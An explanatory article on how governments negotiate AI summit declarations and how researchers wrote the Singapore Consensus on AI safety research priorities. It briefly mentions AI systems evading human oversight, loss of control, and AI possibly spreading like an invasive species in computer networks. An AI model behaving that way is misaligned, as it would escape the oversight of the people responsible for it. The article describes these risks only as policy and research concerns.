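# AI summit statements negotiated by governments and AI safety research agendas written by scientists

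## What are the two kinds of document, and who writes them?

Since November 2023, governments have held a series of international AI summits and issued joint texts at each one about what AI should do for people, what dangers it carries and what states intend to do about them. Meanwhile, AI researchers have begun to write their own international documents, which list the research they think would make AI systems safer. The two kinds of document share much of their vocabulary, and some of the same people attend both kinds of meeting. But governments and researchers produce them in different ways, and readers need to know who agreed to a sentence, and in what capacity, to judge how much weight to give it.

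A *negotiated statement* is a text that several governments endorse after their officials have agreed on its wording. The host country writes the first draft, and officials from the other governments ask for changes until all of them can accept it. Each government must then approve the text, sometimes by a formal procedure. Before the EU could endorse the statement of the Paris summit in February 2025, its member states had to vote. According to the Council of the European Union's *End of Written Procedure* (2025), the vote opened on 5 February, was extended twice and closed on the evening of 6 February, with every delegation in favour. The summit began four days later. The following year, the Council's secretariat sent the member states a revised draft of the New Delhi declaration, *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), eight days before that summit opened. In at least these two cases, the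 text was well advanced before any leader arrived.

Such a text lists states and international organisations at the end. Hosts have given the list different headings: "the countries represented" at Bletchley Park, "signatory countries" in Paris, and "endorsing countries" in New Delhi. Whatever the heading, each government listed has made a *political commitment*, a promise between governments that is not legally binding. "Signing" and "endorsing" both mean agreeing to be listed. A government can also join later, as New Zealand did when it joined the Bletchley text on 23 October 2024, almost a year after the summit.

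An *expert agenda* is a document in which researchers, speaking for themselves, set out which research should be done. They draft it, decide what stays in, and are named on it as individuals. A scientist employed by a government may well contribute, but that does not make the document the government's position.

### The summits so far

The British government held the first meeting, the AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The summit focused on the risks of *frontier AI*, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the day. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) reports that about 150 people attended from governments, companies, universities and civil society.

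South Korea and Britain co-chaired the second summit, in Seoul on 21 and 22 May 2024. They added innovation and inclusivity to safety as aims. Leaders called the three "interrelated goals" in the declaration, which the Australian government republished as *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024).

France followed with the AI Action Summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025 and framed it around the public interest and the gap between countries with and without access to AI. The text published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) lists accessibility first among its priorities. Trust and safety come near the end, in a paragraph that commends the two earlier summits.

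India held the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026 and presented it as a meeting about sharing AI's benefits, under a Sanskrit motto meaning welfare and happiness for all. The programme had seven "chakras", or pillars, including skills, energy efficiency and the use of AI in science. *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), as posted on the website of India's embassy in Belgrade, has a section on "secure and trusted AI" but does not use the word "safety".

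Switzerland will hold the fifth summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027. Its theme is "Bridging Innovation and Trust", and the Swiss government's *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) pairs prosperity for all with "trustworthy, responsible and safe use". The government has appointed Fabiola Gianotti, who directed the particle physics laboratory CERN until 2025, to help shape the programme.

*Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (Brookings, 2026), written by two participants in the Indian summit, describes a steady shift in focus from safety through "action" to the spread of AI and economic development. The summits' names fit this account, since only the first included "safety". The paper describes Bletchley as a closed event and the Indian summit, which was open to 300,000 people, as "more of a tradeshow than a policy conference". It also reports plenty of discussion of testing and standards in New Delhi,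 so safety was still being discussed, even if the declarations alone might suggest otherwise.

### The forms a summit text can take

A single summit can produce several texts, and they differ in who agreed to them. The Seoul summit produced three in two days. On the first day, the leaders of ten countries and the EU agreed to a *leaders' declaration*, nine paragraphs of general aims. They annexed to it a *statement of intent*, a narrower text in which governments announce what they hope to do together in one field. This one covered the science of AI safety, and in it the leaders wrote of exchanging test methods and data sets and building an international network. On the second day, ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed to a *ministerial statement*.

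At the Seoul summit, the ministers' statement was more detailed than the leaders' declaration. The ministers named two abilities of an AI system that could pose severe risks: helping someone to make chemical or biological weapons, and evading human oversight. They also planned to work out at what point such risks would become severe. The texts from the later summits in Paris and New Delhi do not distinguish between leaders and ministers. They are written in the name of "participants", with a list of governments and international organisations underneath.

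A *chair's statement* differs from a negotiated declaration in that the host issues it on its own authority, and the other participants need not approve it. The British government published both a negotiated declaration and a chair's summary from the Bletchley summit, within a day of each other.

The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) makes nearly all its important statements as "we", meaning the EU and 28 countries, including China and the United States. These governments affirmed that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and resolved to support an international network of research on frontier safety. They were careful about what companies should do, encouraging developers to provide "context-appropriate transparency and accountability" about their plans for dealing with dangerous capabilities.

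The chair's summary is much bolder than the declaration because it includes ideas with varying levels of support. It mostly replaces "we" with "participants agreed", "multiple participants suggested", "it was suggested" and "there was a debate", and the British government alone decided which phrase to use for each idea. The summary lists eight more ambitious matters for later summits. One is that governments might in some circumstances presume a model dangerous until its developer proves it safe, and the model would have to pass through "gates" before release. Another is that governments would test models while companies are still training them. Several participants wanted the existing voluntary commitments to become law eventually. None of this is in the declaration. The summary also contains points that the British government described as its own priorities, "beyond its role as Chair",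 which a careless reader could mistake for international findings.

The notes from the first day's roundtables went further still. Each roundtable had its own chair, and the British government published the chairs' notes as *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), with a warning that it did so as chair of the summit and that the notes were not British policy. Josephine Teo, a Singaporean minister, chaired the roundtable on loss of control, and its notes raise the possibility of a pause in some aspects of frontier AI development. That idea would probably not have survived a negotiation among 28 countries, but it could be published here because nobody had to sign the notes.

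Some chair's statements are closer to negotiated texts. On the second day at Bletchley, a smaller group met to discuss testing new models. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the chair's statement on that session, reports what named governments plan to do. It lists the participants as ten countries, the EU, and companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. China, which had joined the declaration the day before, is not listed. The same ten countries and the EU later agreed the leaders' declaration in Seoul. *Safety Testing* is also more guarded than the summary published the same day. The summary says that countries and companies "agreed to state-led testing" of the next models before release, while *Safety Testing* says that they "recognised the importance" of collaborating on tests, and that governments recognised "their increasing role" in seeing that outside evaluations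 take place. When a host's summary and a more specific text describe the same promise, it is safer to rely on the more specific text.

Companies can also make promises at a summit. In Seoul, 16 firms took on *voluntary company commitments*, as Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reported, and the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) added more signatories up to February 2025. In New Delhi, India announced a similar set, the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, which both Indian companies and global developers signed, according to Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026). Governments publicise such texts and may have pressed for them, but the companies make the promises. In the Seoul Declaration, the leaders only "note" the companies' commitments, which is one of the weakest forms of acknowledgement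 in diplomatic usage.

### AI safety institutes

Several of these texts mention *AI safety institutes*, which are government bodies that test AI systems and study their risks. The British government launched its own at Bletchley and called it the world's first. The institute was meant to give the state enough technical skill to examine frontier models itself, and its first task was to have a testing process ready for the models due in 2024. In Seoul, the leaders described the institutes' work as research, testing and writing guidance. The Bletchley and Seoul texts do not give an institute the power to license a model or keep it off the market.

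The institutes' names have changed with the politics. The American institute is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, though Brookings noted that as of March 2026 it still convened the international network of these bodies. That network grew out of the ambition the leaders had stated in Seoul and began work in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. It has since also dropped "safety" from its name. Singapore has an institute too, and it publishes the best-known expert agenda.

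### What the scientists write

Angela McLean, the British government's chief scientific adviser, chaired a Bletchley roundtable on what scientists should do about AI. Its conclusions included "We need a list of open research questions". In the declaration, governments supported research on frontier safety in general terms but left it to others to list the questions.

The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) is a list of roughly that kind. It came out of a meeting in Singapore on 26 April 2025 and appeared on 8 May. More than 100 people from universities, companies and governments took part, from 11 countries according to *Strengthening global AI Safety*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy website. The organisers wanted to identify and prioritise the areas of technical safety research that experts broadly agree are valuable.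 On the Singapore Conference on AI's page for the Consensus (2025), they called it a "living document" and invited further views from researchers.

They have since revised it. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) appeared in July 2026, with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries and new attention to AI agents and to society's ability to withstand harm. Its table of contents alone shows how different it is from a summit declaration. The list of contributors comes first, before the executive summary. The chapter on risk assessment has separate parts on evaluating systems, estimating the risk of losing control of them, and building secure test facilities. A section near the front arranges the research priorities by policy area, evidently for officials.

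Governments had some part in the expert agenda. Singapore's government hosted the meeting, and officials from other countries attended, but they did not have to clear the wording with their capitals.

The Singapore Consensus builds on the *International AI Safety Report*, which scientists also wrote, but at the request of governments. The countries at Bletchley agreed to support a "State of the Science" report on frontier AI, and the British government commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, to chair the writing group. Academics were to write it, with advice from a panel that included representatives of the participating countries. The report assesses the evidence on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks follow and how well the known safeguards work. It points out gaps in that evidence but does not set a research agenda or demand particular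 laws. In Seoul, the leaders said they intended to use such assessments to guide their policies "where appropriate".

### Two meanings of consensus

Diplomats and scientists both call the outcome of their meetings a consensus, but they mean different things by the word. The British chair's summary credits the Bletchley Declaration with "a shared consensus on the opportunities and risks of AI", and the organisers in Singapore hoped to demonstrate "substantial consensus" on research.

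Suppose ten governments are negotiating the sentence "Developers should let outside inspectors test their models before release." Nine accept it, but the tenth objects because it fears for its companies' trade secrets. The officials replace the sentence with "We encourage appropriate testing." The ten now have *diplomatic consensus*, which means that no participating government objects to the text. Nine of them preferred the first sentence, and one or two may think the new one is worthless.

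A research agenda written by scientists reflects *expert consensus*, meaning that the contributing researchers broadly agree on the content. Suppose nine of ten scientists think that better ways of testing models before release are an urgent research problem, while the tenth thinks the money would do more good elsewhere. If the tenth fails to persuade the others, the sentence calling the problem urgent stays as it was.

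A single objection was enough to change the governments' text but did not change the scientists'. Diplomatic consensus therefore shows the most that every government on the list would accept, and it is weak evidence of what any one of them believes. Expert consensus is better evidence of belief, but only for the people the organisers invited, and ten other scientists might have split six to four. Both kinds of consensus also leave out those who could not accept the final text, because a scientist can withdraw from the list of contributors and a government can decline to sign, as the United States did in Paris.

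## How do officials agree on the wording of a summit statement?

Officials settle the wording of a summit statement in the weeks and months before the summit, often by email and video call, so that it is ready for leaders to sign when they arrive. By the time a government declines to sign, as the United States did in Paris, the wording has usually been fixed for days. The host usually writes a draft, other governments send comments, and the host marks the words still in dispute. Senior officials then negotiate those words, and the text is final once a deadline for last objections has passed. No treaty or rulebook requires a host to follow all of these steps, and practice varies.

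### From host draft to closed text

The country that writes the first version of the text, called the *host draft*, has an advantage because the other governments work through the topics it picked. To add a topic, a government has to propose it and persuade all the others to keep it. India's draft had one section for each of the seven pillars of its summit programme, and the final declaration has the same seven sections.

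A host may consult widely first. France and India, which co-chaired the Paris summit, set up a working group on AI governance with 29 states, six international organisations, seven technology companies and ten civil society organisations. It met for seven months under Abhishek Singh of India's IT ministry and Henri Verdier of the French foreign ministry. Singh and Verdier explain in *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance* that the members mapped the subjects that AI governance covers, from technical standards to ethics guidelines, and looked for gaps and overlaps.

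Once a draft has been shared, governments send written comments, typically proposing changes to particular sentences, but they rarely publish these comments. Austria sent comments on the Paris text on 31 January 2025, ten days before the summit, according to the Austrian Parliament's *Draft Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an entry in its register of EU documents.

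Where the comments conflict, the host can put the disputed words in square brackets. *Bracketed text* is wording that at least one government has not accepted, and everything outside the brackets is provisionally agreed. For example, a draft might read, "Countries [will] [should] classify AI systems by risk [and publish the results]." Here, some governments want a promise ("will"), others want only advice ("should"), and at least one has not agreed to publish the results.

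Officials can remove a bracket by deleting the words inside it, such as "and publish the results", so that the sentence ends at "risk". They can also add "where appropriate", which lets each government decide when the sentence applies to it, and a government that feared "will" may then accept it. Or they can replace a word with a vaguer one that each side can interpret in its own way, such as "consider" instead of "classify". All three methods remove the objection by weakening the sentence, which is why a sentence that has been negotiated for a long time often seems to have little content.

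In the Bletchley Declaration, the UK government and the other signatories recognised that countries "should consider the importance of" proportionate regulation that favours innovation. They added that countries might, "where appropriate", sort risks into categories that suit their own circumstances. The EU, which was then negotiating a law that sorts AI systems by risk, could accept this wording, and so could a government that had no intention of passing such a law.

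A summit statement can contain many hedges. The New Delhi declaration uses the word "voluntary" ten times, and in six places governments merely "take note" of an initiative. The finished text doesn't show which of these hedges were in India's first draft and which India added to satisfy somebody. Brackets in a draft would show this, but the Paris and New Delhi drafts that reached journalists and EU member states have none. Either the officials had already settled their disputes by then, or they were leaving them out of the drafts.

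When written comments no longer narrow the differences, the text passes to the *sherpas*, who negotiate on behalf of heads of government. Unlike a ministry specialist, who may have instructions on one paragraph and no authority over the rest, a sherpa can give way on one paragraph in return for another, and can ask the leader whether a particular word is worth arguing over.

At the end of the negotiation, the host has to confirm that no government still objects. One method is a *silence procedure*, in which the host circulates the text with a deadline and treats it as agreed unless a government objects in time. This suits a government that dislikes the text but does not want to fight over it, because it never has to approve the text explicitly. But a small foreign ministry that misses the email can lose its chance to object. The drafts and EU papers from the Paris and New Delhi summits do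 not show whether either host used this procedure.

Once the text is closed, a government that asks for another change is asking all the others to start negotiating again. But a government that did not object to the wording can still decide, days later, not to sign the statement.

### The Bletchley negotiation

Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, had two senior people working on the first summit. Matt Clifford was his sherpa for it (Schneider 2024, *Matt Clifford on China, AI Safety and Entrepreneurship*). Clifford came from outside diplomacy. He had co-founded a startup incubator and chaired ARIA, a British agency that funds ambitious research. Jonathan Black was the more conventional negotiator. The Ditchley Foundation's profile, *Jonathan Black*, lists his posts as G7 and G20 sherpa, deputy national security adviser, Brexit negotiator and the prime minister's representative at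 Bletchley Park.

Officials needed wording that both the United States and China would accept. Schneider's introduction to the interview with Clifford mentions "surprising commonalities in China's perspectives on AI safety", which suggests that the British side found less disagreement than it had expected. That is only the British view, and in any case it is easier to agree that AI is dangerous than to agree on what to do about it.

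Having separate texts also made agreement easier. China joined the general declaration but was not listed for the session on testing new models, which had its own chair's statement. Britain could therefore include China in the broad text without having to agree the more specific one with it. In a single document, Britain would have had to weaken the passage on testing, lose a signatory, or both.

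The British government published the Bletchley declaration on the first day of the two-day meeting, so officials had evidently finished the wording before the ministers sat down to talk. *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*, an essay from the Blavatnik School of Government at Oxford, suggests that "summit" may have been the wrong word for the event. The word can make Europeans think of exhausted leaders who argue over text until four in the morning and then produce a binding agreement, and Bletchley "was never going to do that".

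### How the EU prepares to sign

The EU's preparations are easier to follow than most because its member states meet in the Council, which registers its papers, and the Austrian Parliament lists many of them online. The EU also matters more to a host than a single endorser would, because all 27 member states endorsed the Paris and New Delhi texts in their own names too. Together, the EU and its member states make up 28 of the 60 entries on the Paris list that the Prime Minister of Canada published, and 28 of the 89 on the New Delhi list.

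The EU classes summit statements as *non-binding instruments* and has a procedure for them. The secretaries-general of the Council, the European Commission and the EU's diplomatic service agreed on this procedure in December 2017. The Commission, the EU's executive, negotiates and signs the text. The member states are involved before the Commission starts negotiating and again before it endorses the result.

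Before New Delhi this took about five weeks. On 15 January 2026 the Council's secretariat circulated the Council of the EU's *Commission's intention to enter into discussions* (2026), the notice that opens the first step. It was meant for a meeting, a week later, of the working party on telecommunications, a group of national officials who usually handle EU telecoms and digital law. The same group returned to the subject on 29 January. The Council of the EU's *Notice of Meeting and Provisional Agenda* (2026) listed the summit third for that day, after the Commission's work programme and the impact assessment for a law on digital networks. The Commission was to report on the talks, and the member states were to exchange views.

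The working party received a revised draft of the declaration on 10 February. Three days later, the secretariat began the second step by sending out the text that the Commission would endorse, in the Council of the EU's *Declaration to be endorsed by the Commission on behalf of the Union* (2026). The member states' ambassadors in Brussels had the text on their agenda for 18 February, when the Council asked them to approve it by written procedure, a vote by email. Leaders met in New Delhi the next day. On 20 February, the European Commission announced in *European Union endorses Leaders' Declaration at AI Summit in India* (2026) that Henna Virkkunen, one of its vice-presidents, would endorse the declaration for the EU.

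The steps before Paris were much the same, but the EU started earlier and left fuller records. According to the Council of the EU's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence* (2025), the Commission gave notice on 19 November 2024 and on 2 December received authority to negotiate. The ministers who granted it were meeting in Brussels on employment and social policy, but they could do so because in EU law the Council is one body whichever ministers attend. The Commission then took drafts to the telecommunications working party on 14, 21 and 31 January and invited written feedback. On 4 February it submitted a final version, revised in response to the feedback.

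In the vote that followed, governments had to reply in order to agree, unlike in a silence procedure, where no reply counts as agreement. In the Council of the EU's *Written procedure to approve the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the secretariat asked each government to "answer YES or NO" by noon the next day. The need for explicit replies may be why the secretariat had to extend the deadline twice before it could report a unanimous yes.

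Italy accepted the wording of the Paris statement but recorded a reservation about one sentence. That sentence announces a "major Public Interest AI Platform and Incubator", a scheme to support AI projects for the public good. Italy did not ask France to change it. In a declaration for the minutes of the Council of the European Union, Italy said that too few details were available and reserved the right to decide later whether to join the scheme.

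This gives a host a reason to finish the text early. In both years the member states had the final text about six days before the leaders met. If a host had made a serious change after that, the Commission would presumably have had to ask 27 governments for approval again just before the summit. Other governments have their own clearance procedures, so a host that needs several dozen of them to agree cannot keep changing the text until the last evening.

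### The Paris text

The newsletter Transformer obtained a full draft of the Paris statement, which its *Leaked* reproduces. The draft is dated 30 January 2025, eleven days before the summit opened, and is almost word for word the same as the Élysée's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), which the French president's office released on 11 February. Officials had already written about the summit in the past tense, with phrases such as "This Summit has highlighted the importance of reinforcing the diversity of the AI ecosystem" and, about AI and energy, "We have discussed, at a Summit for the first time".

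The Council of the EU's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) is a third version. The Council's secretariat recirculated the text on 7 February, just after member states had approved it, with what it called a minor update to the title. Apart from layout, the three versions differ as follows.

| | Leaked draft, 30 January (Transformer) | EU copy, 7 February (Council of the EU) | Released text, 11 February (Élysée) |
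|---|---|---|---|
| Number of countries taking part | "XX" | "XX" | "over 100" |
| Sentence on existing work on AI governance | "We take notes of efforts and discussions" in international bodies | "We have worked towards a mapping of existing areas" | Same as the leaked draft |
| Footnotes | None | One | Three |

The sentence about a mapping almost certainly refers to the working group that Singh and Verdier chaired. Besides its map of topics, the group had compiled a review of international organisations' work on AI governance, based on the organisations' own descriptions. The group's rapporteurs chose not to publish the review because they had "neither the capacity nor the legitimacy" to check those descriptions. Some governments may have been reluctant to take credit in a public statement for work that the public could not see. But the order of events is unclear, because the final wording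 is in the draft with the earliest date. Either officials changed the sentence and then changed it back, or two versions were in circulation at once. In any case, the EU's member states voted for a minor sentence that is missing from the text the EU signed.

One of the three footnotes, already in the EU's copy, limits the statement to civil uses of AI and so excludes military AI. Another names the nine "founding members" of the public interest platform: Kenya, Germany, Chile, Finland, Slovenia, France, Nigeria, Morocco and India. Any other government could therefore sign a statement celebrating the platform without appearing to have joined it, which had been Italy's worry. The last footnote ties the phrase "multistakeholder dialogues" to the World Summit on the Information Society, a UN process on the internet and digital development. Governments have argued for years about how much say companies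 and campaigners should have in such matters, and they often avoid repeating the argument by referring to language they have already accepted elsewhere. Transformer's copy has no footnotes, but they may have been lost when somebody pasted the text into a web page. The EU's copy is an official document and has only the footnote on civil uses, so officials probably added the other two late, to adjust what the statement meant without reopening the main text.

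Public criticism of the draft in the final week had no visible effect. Transformer's report included a prediction that the United States was unlikely to sign, given the draft's emphasis on diversity, inclusivity and sustainability. Herbie Bradley, a former employee of the UK's AI safety institute, told the newsletter that if the final version was similar, Britain "should strongly consider also declining". Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, called the draft "wholly devoid of any action to address AI risk". France kept the wording that put off the United States and did not add the action Miotti wanted. The American and British governments did not sign.

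The substantive changes had come earlier. *Global AI governance consensus could be established by French summit* (Hersey, 2024) described a draft that the news service MLex had seen by 13 December, two months before the summit. The organisers then hoped for international consensus on a system of AI governance and expected a new global forum, with contributions from the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries that works extensively on AI policy), the Global Partnership on AI and the network of AI safety institutes. By 4 February, the ambitions had shrunk more than once. *Expectations for Paris AI summit agreement further reduced, draft documents show* (Hersey, 2025) reported cuts to what governments would agree on human rights, job protections, the environment and global governance, along with more prominence for the UN and less for the OECD.

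In the adopted statement, governments reaffirmed that they would start a Global Dialogue on AI governance and a scientific panel, both already agreed at the UN, but they added no new forum. They mention the OECD once, in a long list of existing initiatives. In *The Paris AI Action Summit*, Meyer (2025) had thought governance was the topic to watch, and asked whether Paris could begin to bring order to the many competing declarations and standards. The summit hardly began to do this, and Singh and Verdier acknowledged that the working group's exchanges on making standards and policies fit together were "inconclusive".

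The idea of a governance system remained only in the co-chairs' own statement. Singh and Verdier wrote there that the variety of issues called for such a system, and that this "seems clear to the co-chairs", while admitting that the group had not properly debated the question. They could publish that view on their own authority, but without a proper debate they could not have put it into a text for some sixty signatories.

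The list of signatories was less settled than the wording. The Élysée's release lists 73 signatories, with Estonia appearing twice. After the states come 15 organisations, including the UN, the OECD, a European consumer association, the university Sciences Po and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Canadian version has 60 entries. It adds Cambodia, lists Estonia once, and keeps only two organisations, the EU and the African Union Commission. On the day of release, readers could therefore be unsure which governments had signed and whether a company could be a signatory.

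### The New Delhi text

India's text was at least as stable in its final days. Only six things changed between the revised draft that the Council of the European Union circulated on 10 February 2026 and the final version on the website of the Embassy of India in Belgrade. "In complimentarily with" became "in complementarity with", and "we will work to fostering" became "we will work to foster". The final version also uses the British spelling of "centered", adds a comma, and removes a placeholder for the number of countries. The heading above the list of names, "Endorsing countries", now covers international organisations too. The copy that went to EU governments on 13 February still had the grammatical mistakes, so it seems nobody was working on the sentences by then.

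*AI Impact Summit Raises India's Profile in Global AI Landscape* (2026), a report by the consultancy DGA Group, describes more important changes at an earlier stage. DGA writes that India had proposed an "AI Safety Commons", a shared collection of tools and tests for AI systems, which became the "Trusted AI Commons" during the negotiations. DGA also notes that the declaration does not contain the word "inclusivity", a central theme of Indian Prime Minister Narendra Modi's speech, and writes that certain provisions "appear to have been softened under external pressure".

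The draft of 10 February already has "Trusted AI Commons" and no form of the word "inclusive", so if India made these changes under pressure, it did so before then. The draft is also labelled "revised", which means that an older version existed. The summit's own vocabulary gives some support to the claim about "inclusivity". The Carnegie Endowment (2026) lists a working group on "inclusion", while the corresponding section of the declaration is headed "Access for Social Empowerment". The word was unremarkable in earlier texts. The governments at Bletchley resolved to work together "in an inclusive manner", and the French put "inclusive" in their title. Its absence from the New Delhi text is hard to attribute to chance, especially since the host's leader gave a speech about inclusivity at the summit.

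The evidence for the renamed Commons is weaker. DGA, which advises companies on dealing with governments, names no source for it, and settling the matter would require a draft with the old name. The change is believable because the declaration avoids the word "safety" everywhere else. DGA also reports, again without a source, that the EU endorsed the declaration but withheld support for some of its projects because they duplicated work at the UN. If so, the EU did in New Delhi roughly what Italy had done before Paris. The wording made this easy, since a government that "takes note" of a project has not promised to support it.

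India spent the last days of the summit collecting signatures. On Friday 20 February, IT minister Ashwini Vaishnaw told reporters that there was "huge consensus on the declaration" but would not describe its contents. More than 70 governments and organisations had signed, and Vaishnaw hoped to pass 80. "We are just trying to maximize the number," the minister said, as quoted in Arab News' *Global AI summit in India still without final statement*. Some of the contents were public by then. On the same day, MLex's *India AI summit declaration calls for democratizing AI resources, trustworthy tech* (2026) described a draft under consideration in the EU, and the Commission quoted a line of the declaration in its press release. According to Time, Vaishnaw promised the final draft and the full list of signatories for Saturday.

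Journalists were still waiting for the declaration on Saturday afternoon. India released it later that day with the support of 86 countries and two international organisations, according to TRT World's *Nations call for trustworthy, secure AI in New Delhi declaration*. The embassy's list has 87 countries, along with the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. The United States and Britain are on it this time. It also includes China, Russia and Ukraine, and Iran and Israel.

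## How do scientists write a shared research agenda?

Unlike a summit statement, the Singapore Consensus did not need any government to approve its wording. The researchers published the first edition in May 2025, twelve days after they met. Most of the work came before the meeting, when a small committee prepared a draft for a larger group to comment on, much as academics write a long review article. Governments were still involved, and two Singaporean officials helped to coordinate the writing.

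### The first edition

An eight-member planning committee drafted *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025). Three members worked at American universities: Dawn Song and Stuart Russell at Berkeley, and Max Tegmark at MIT. Lan Xue and Ya-Qin Zhang were at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Yoshua Bengio and Tegan Maharaj were at Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal, and Luke Ong was at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore.

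The committee assembled the draft mostly from existing work. It relied mainly on the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs. It also used at least 13 earlier agendas and surveys, including some from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and from two government bodies, Britain's AI safety institute and the American standards agency NIST. Other groups had therefore already judged most of the topics worth studying, and participants mainly had to decide whether they belonged in a combined list. New ideas were at a disadvantage because a topic that nobody had written up could enter only through the comments.

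Every conference participant received the draft. They commented in writing and in person, and the text went through several rounds of revision. The five "writing coordinators" were Tegmark and Stephen Casper of MIT; Sören Mindermann, who also worked on the International AI Safety Report; and Wan Sie Lee and Vanessa Wilfred of Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA). IMDA is the government agency in charge of telecoms, media and much of the country's AI policy.

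Twelve days is a short time to reorganise a document of this size, so the draft probably fixed the structure before the Singapore meeting began. This gave the planning committee the same kind of advantage as a country that writes a host draft.

### What the writers did with disagreements

Song and colleagues do not describe a vote or any other test of how much support a passage needed. They also did not include the participants' comments, so the text does not show which proposals the writers rejected, but it does show how they handled some of the remaining disputes.

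Researchers define "alignment" in several incompatible ways, depending, for instance, on whether they mean an AI system's goals or only its behaviour. One agenda uses the working definition "ensuring that AI behaves as intended" and includes a glossary, with a note that it records only how the agenda uses each term. A contributor could therefore accept the glossary and still use a different definition elsewhere.

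Other disputes were about facts. One was over the likelihood of *loss of control*, in which AI systems come to operate outside human control and people have no clear way to regain it. The writers quoted the International AI Safety Report on the range of expert opinion instead of looking for a compromise: "some consider it implausible, some consider it likely to occur", and others see a modest risk that deserves attention because the harm could be so severe. They then used the disagreement to argue for research into better ways of estimating the risk, which people in all three camps could support.

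The scientists could print all the views because reporting a disagreement does not oblige anybody to act on it. Officials would probably have settled for vaguer wording.

The loss-of-control section of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* (2026) no longer mentions this split. It describes more experiments and refers to "credible fears in the scientific community" that some AI systems may soon behave like an invasive species in computer networks. The writers do not explain whether expert opinion has converged or they simply dropped the passage, and someone who reads only the new edition could easily assume the first.

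Elsewhere, the 2026 edition is more open about doubts. Most topics now begin with a short note on advantages and challenges. The note on understanding how models think includes the concern that mechanistic interpretability (the study of a model's internal workings) may add little practical value. The note on scalable oversight (using less capable AI systems to supervise more capable ones) includes a warning that the techniques could increase risk if developers use them to build systems that humans cannot monitor. Enthusiasts and sceptics can both sign entries like these, and readers can see the sceptics' objections.

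### The second edition

The organisers brought researchers back to Singapore in May 2026. The report gives the dates as 18 and 19 May, while IMDA's *International Scientific Exchange 2026* (2026) gives the start as 17 May, a day before the main conference opened. The report was published in July, at least six weeks later. The writers evidently kept working on it after the meeting, because the reference list includes a Huawei page on the security of AI agents dated 12 June.

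| | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Meeting | 26 April 2025 | 18 and 19 May 2026 |
| Publication | 8 May 2025 | July 2026 |
| Committee | 8 members, all from universities and research institutes | 14 members, including one Singaporean official |
| Starting point | New consultation draft | The 2025 edition |
| Writers | 5 writing coordinators, 2 of them Singaporean officials | 3 lead writers, with a secretariat |
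| Contributors | More than 100, from 11 countries | More than 100, from 13 countries |
| Sentence stating that contributors speak as individuals | Yes | Not in the main report |

All eight members of the planning committee joined the new steering committee. The six new members were Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua; Bowen Zhou of the Shanghai AI Laboratory; Brian Tse of Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation; Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for large AI developers; Mohan Kankanhalli of the National University of Singapore; and Lee of IMDA. Five members now came from Chinese organisations, up from two, and the committee included members from both industry and the host government. The committee's job also seems to have changed. It designed the draft in 2025, but in 2026 it received the draft for comment along with the other participants.

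The organisers also did more preparation for the next edition. IMDA supported a workshop in Singapore on what that edition should change, and it co-hosted AI Safety Connect's *Frontier Labs AI Safety Workshop*, a closed-door session for AI companies. Its hosts wanted people from "eastern and western" laboratories to develop a shared vocabulary and some trust before work on the new text began.

The hope stated in the introduction changed from wanting to "facilitate meaningful conversations between AI scientists and AI policymakers" in 2025 to highlighting "points of widespread agreement" between the two groups in 2026. The process gives only limited support to this bigger claim, because some policymakers attended but their governments had not agreed to anything.

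### How far governments are inside the process

Singapore played the largest part. Its government hosted both meetings, supplied two of the writing coordinators, provided a secretariat in 2026, and sent at least seven people from its ministries and agencies to the first conference. Other governments' employees contributed too. The 2025 list includes nine people from the AI safety institutes of Britain, Japan, South Korea, France and Singapore, one from the EU's AI Office and one from the Dutch economics ministry. It includes nobody from the American institute, although the draft drew partly on a document from NIST, the institute's parent agency.

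Song and colleagues state under the heading of the 2025 list that contributors' views are "in their individual capacities" and do not necessarily reflect those of their organisations. Under this *individual-capacity rule*, an employee of Japan's institute, for example, can suggest a paragraph without clearance from the foreign ministry. If another government complains, the ministry can answer that the paragraph is not Japan's position, but nobody can later hold Japan to it. The rule also protects companies, so a contribution from somebody at OpenAI does not commit OpenAI to do the research.

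Other meetings tie participants less closely to the resulting document. Concordia AI (2024) summarized a workshop in Singapore at which more than 20 specialists discussed safety testing. The summary attributes no remarks to individuals and includes a warning not to assume that the participants endorse all of it. Contributors to the Consensus risk their reputations more because their names are on the document, but neither edition describes a step at which each of them approved the final text.

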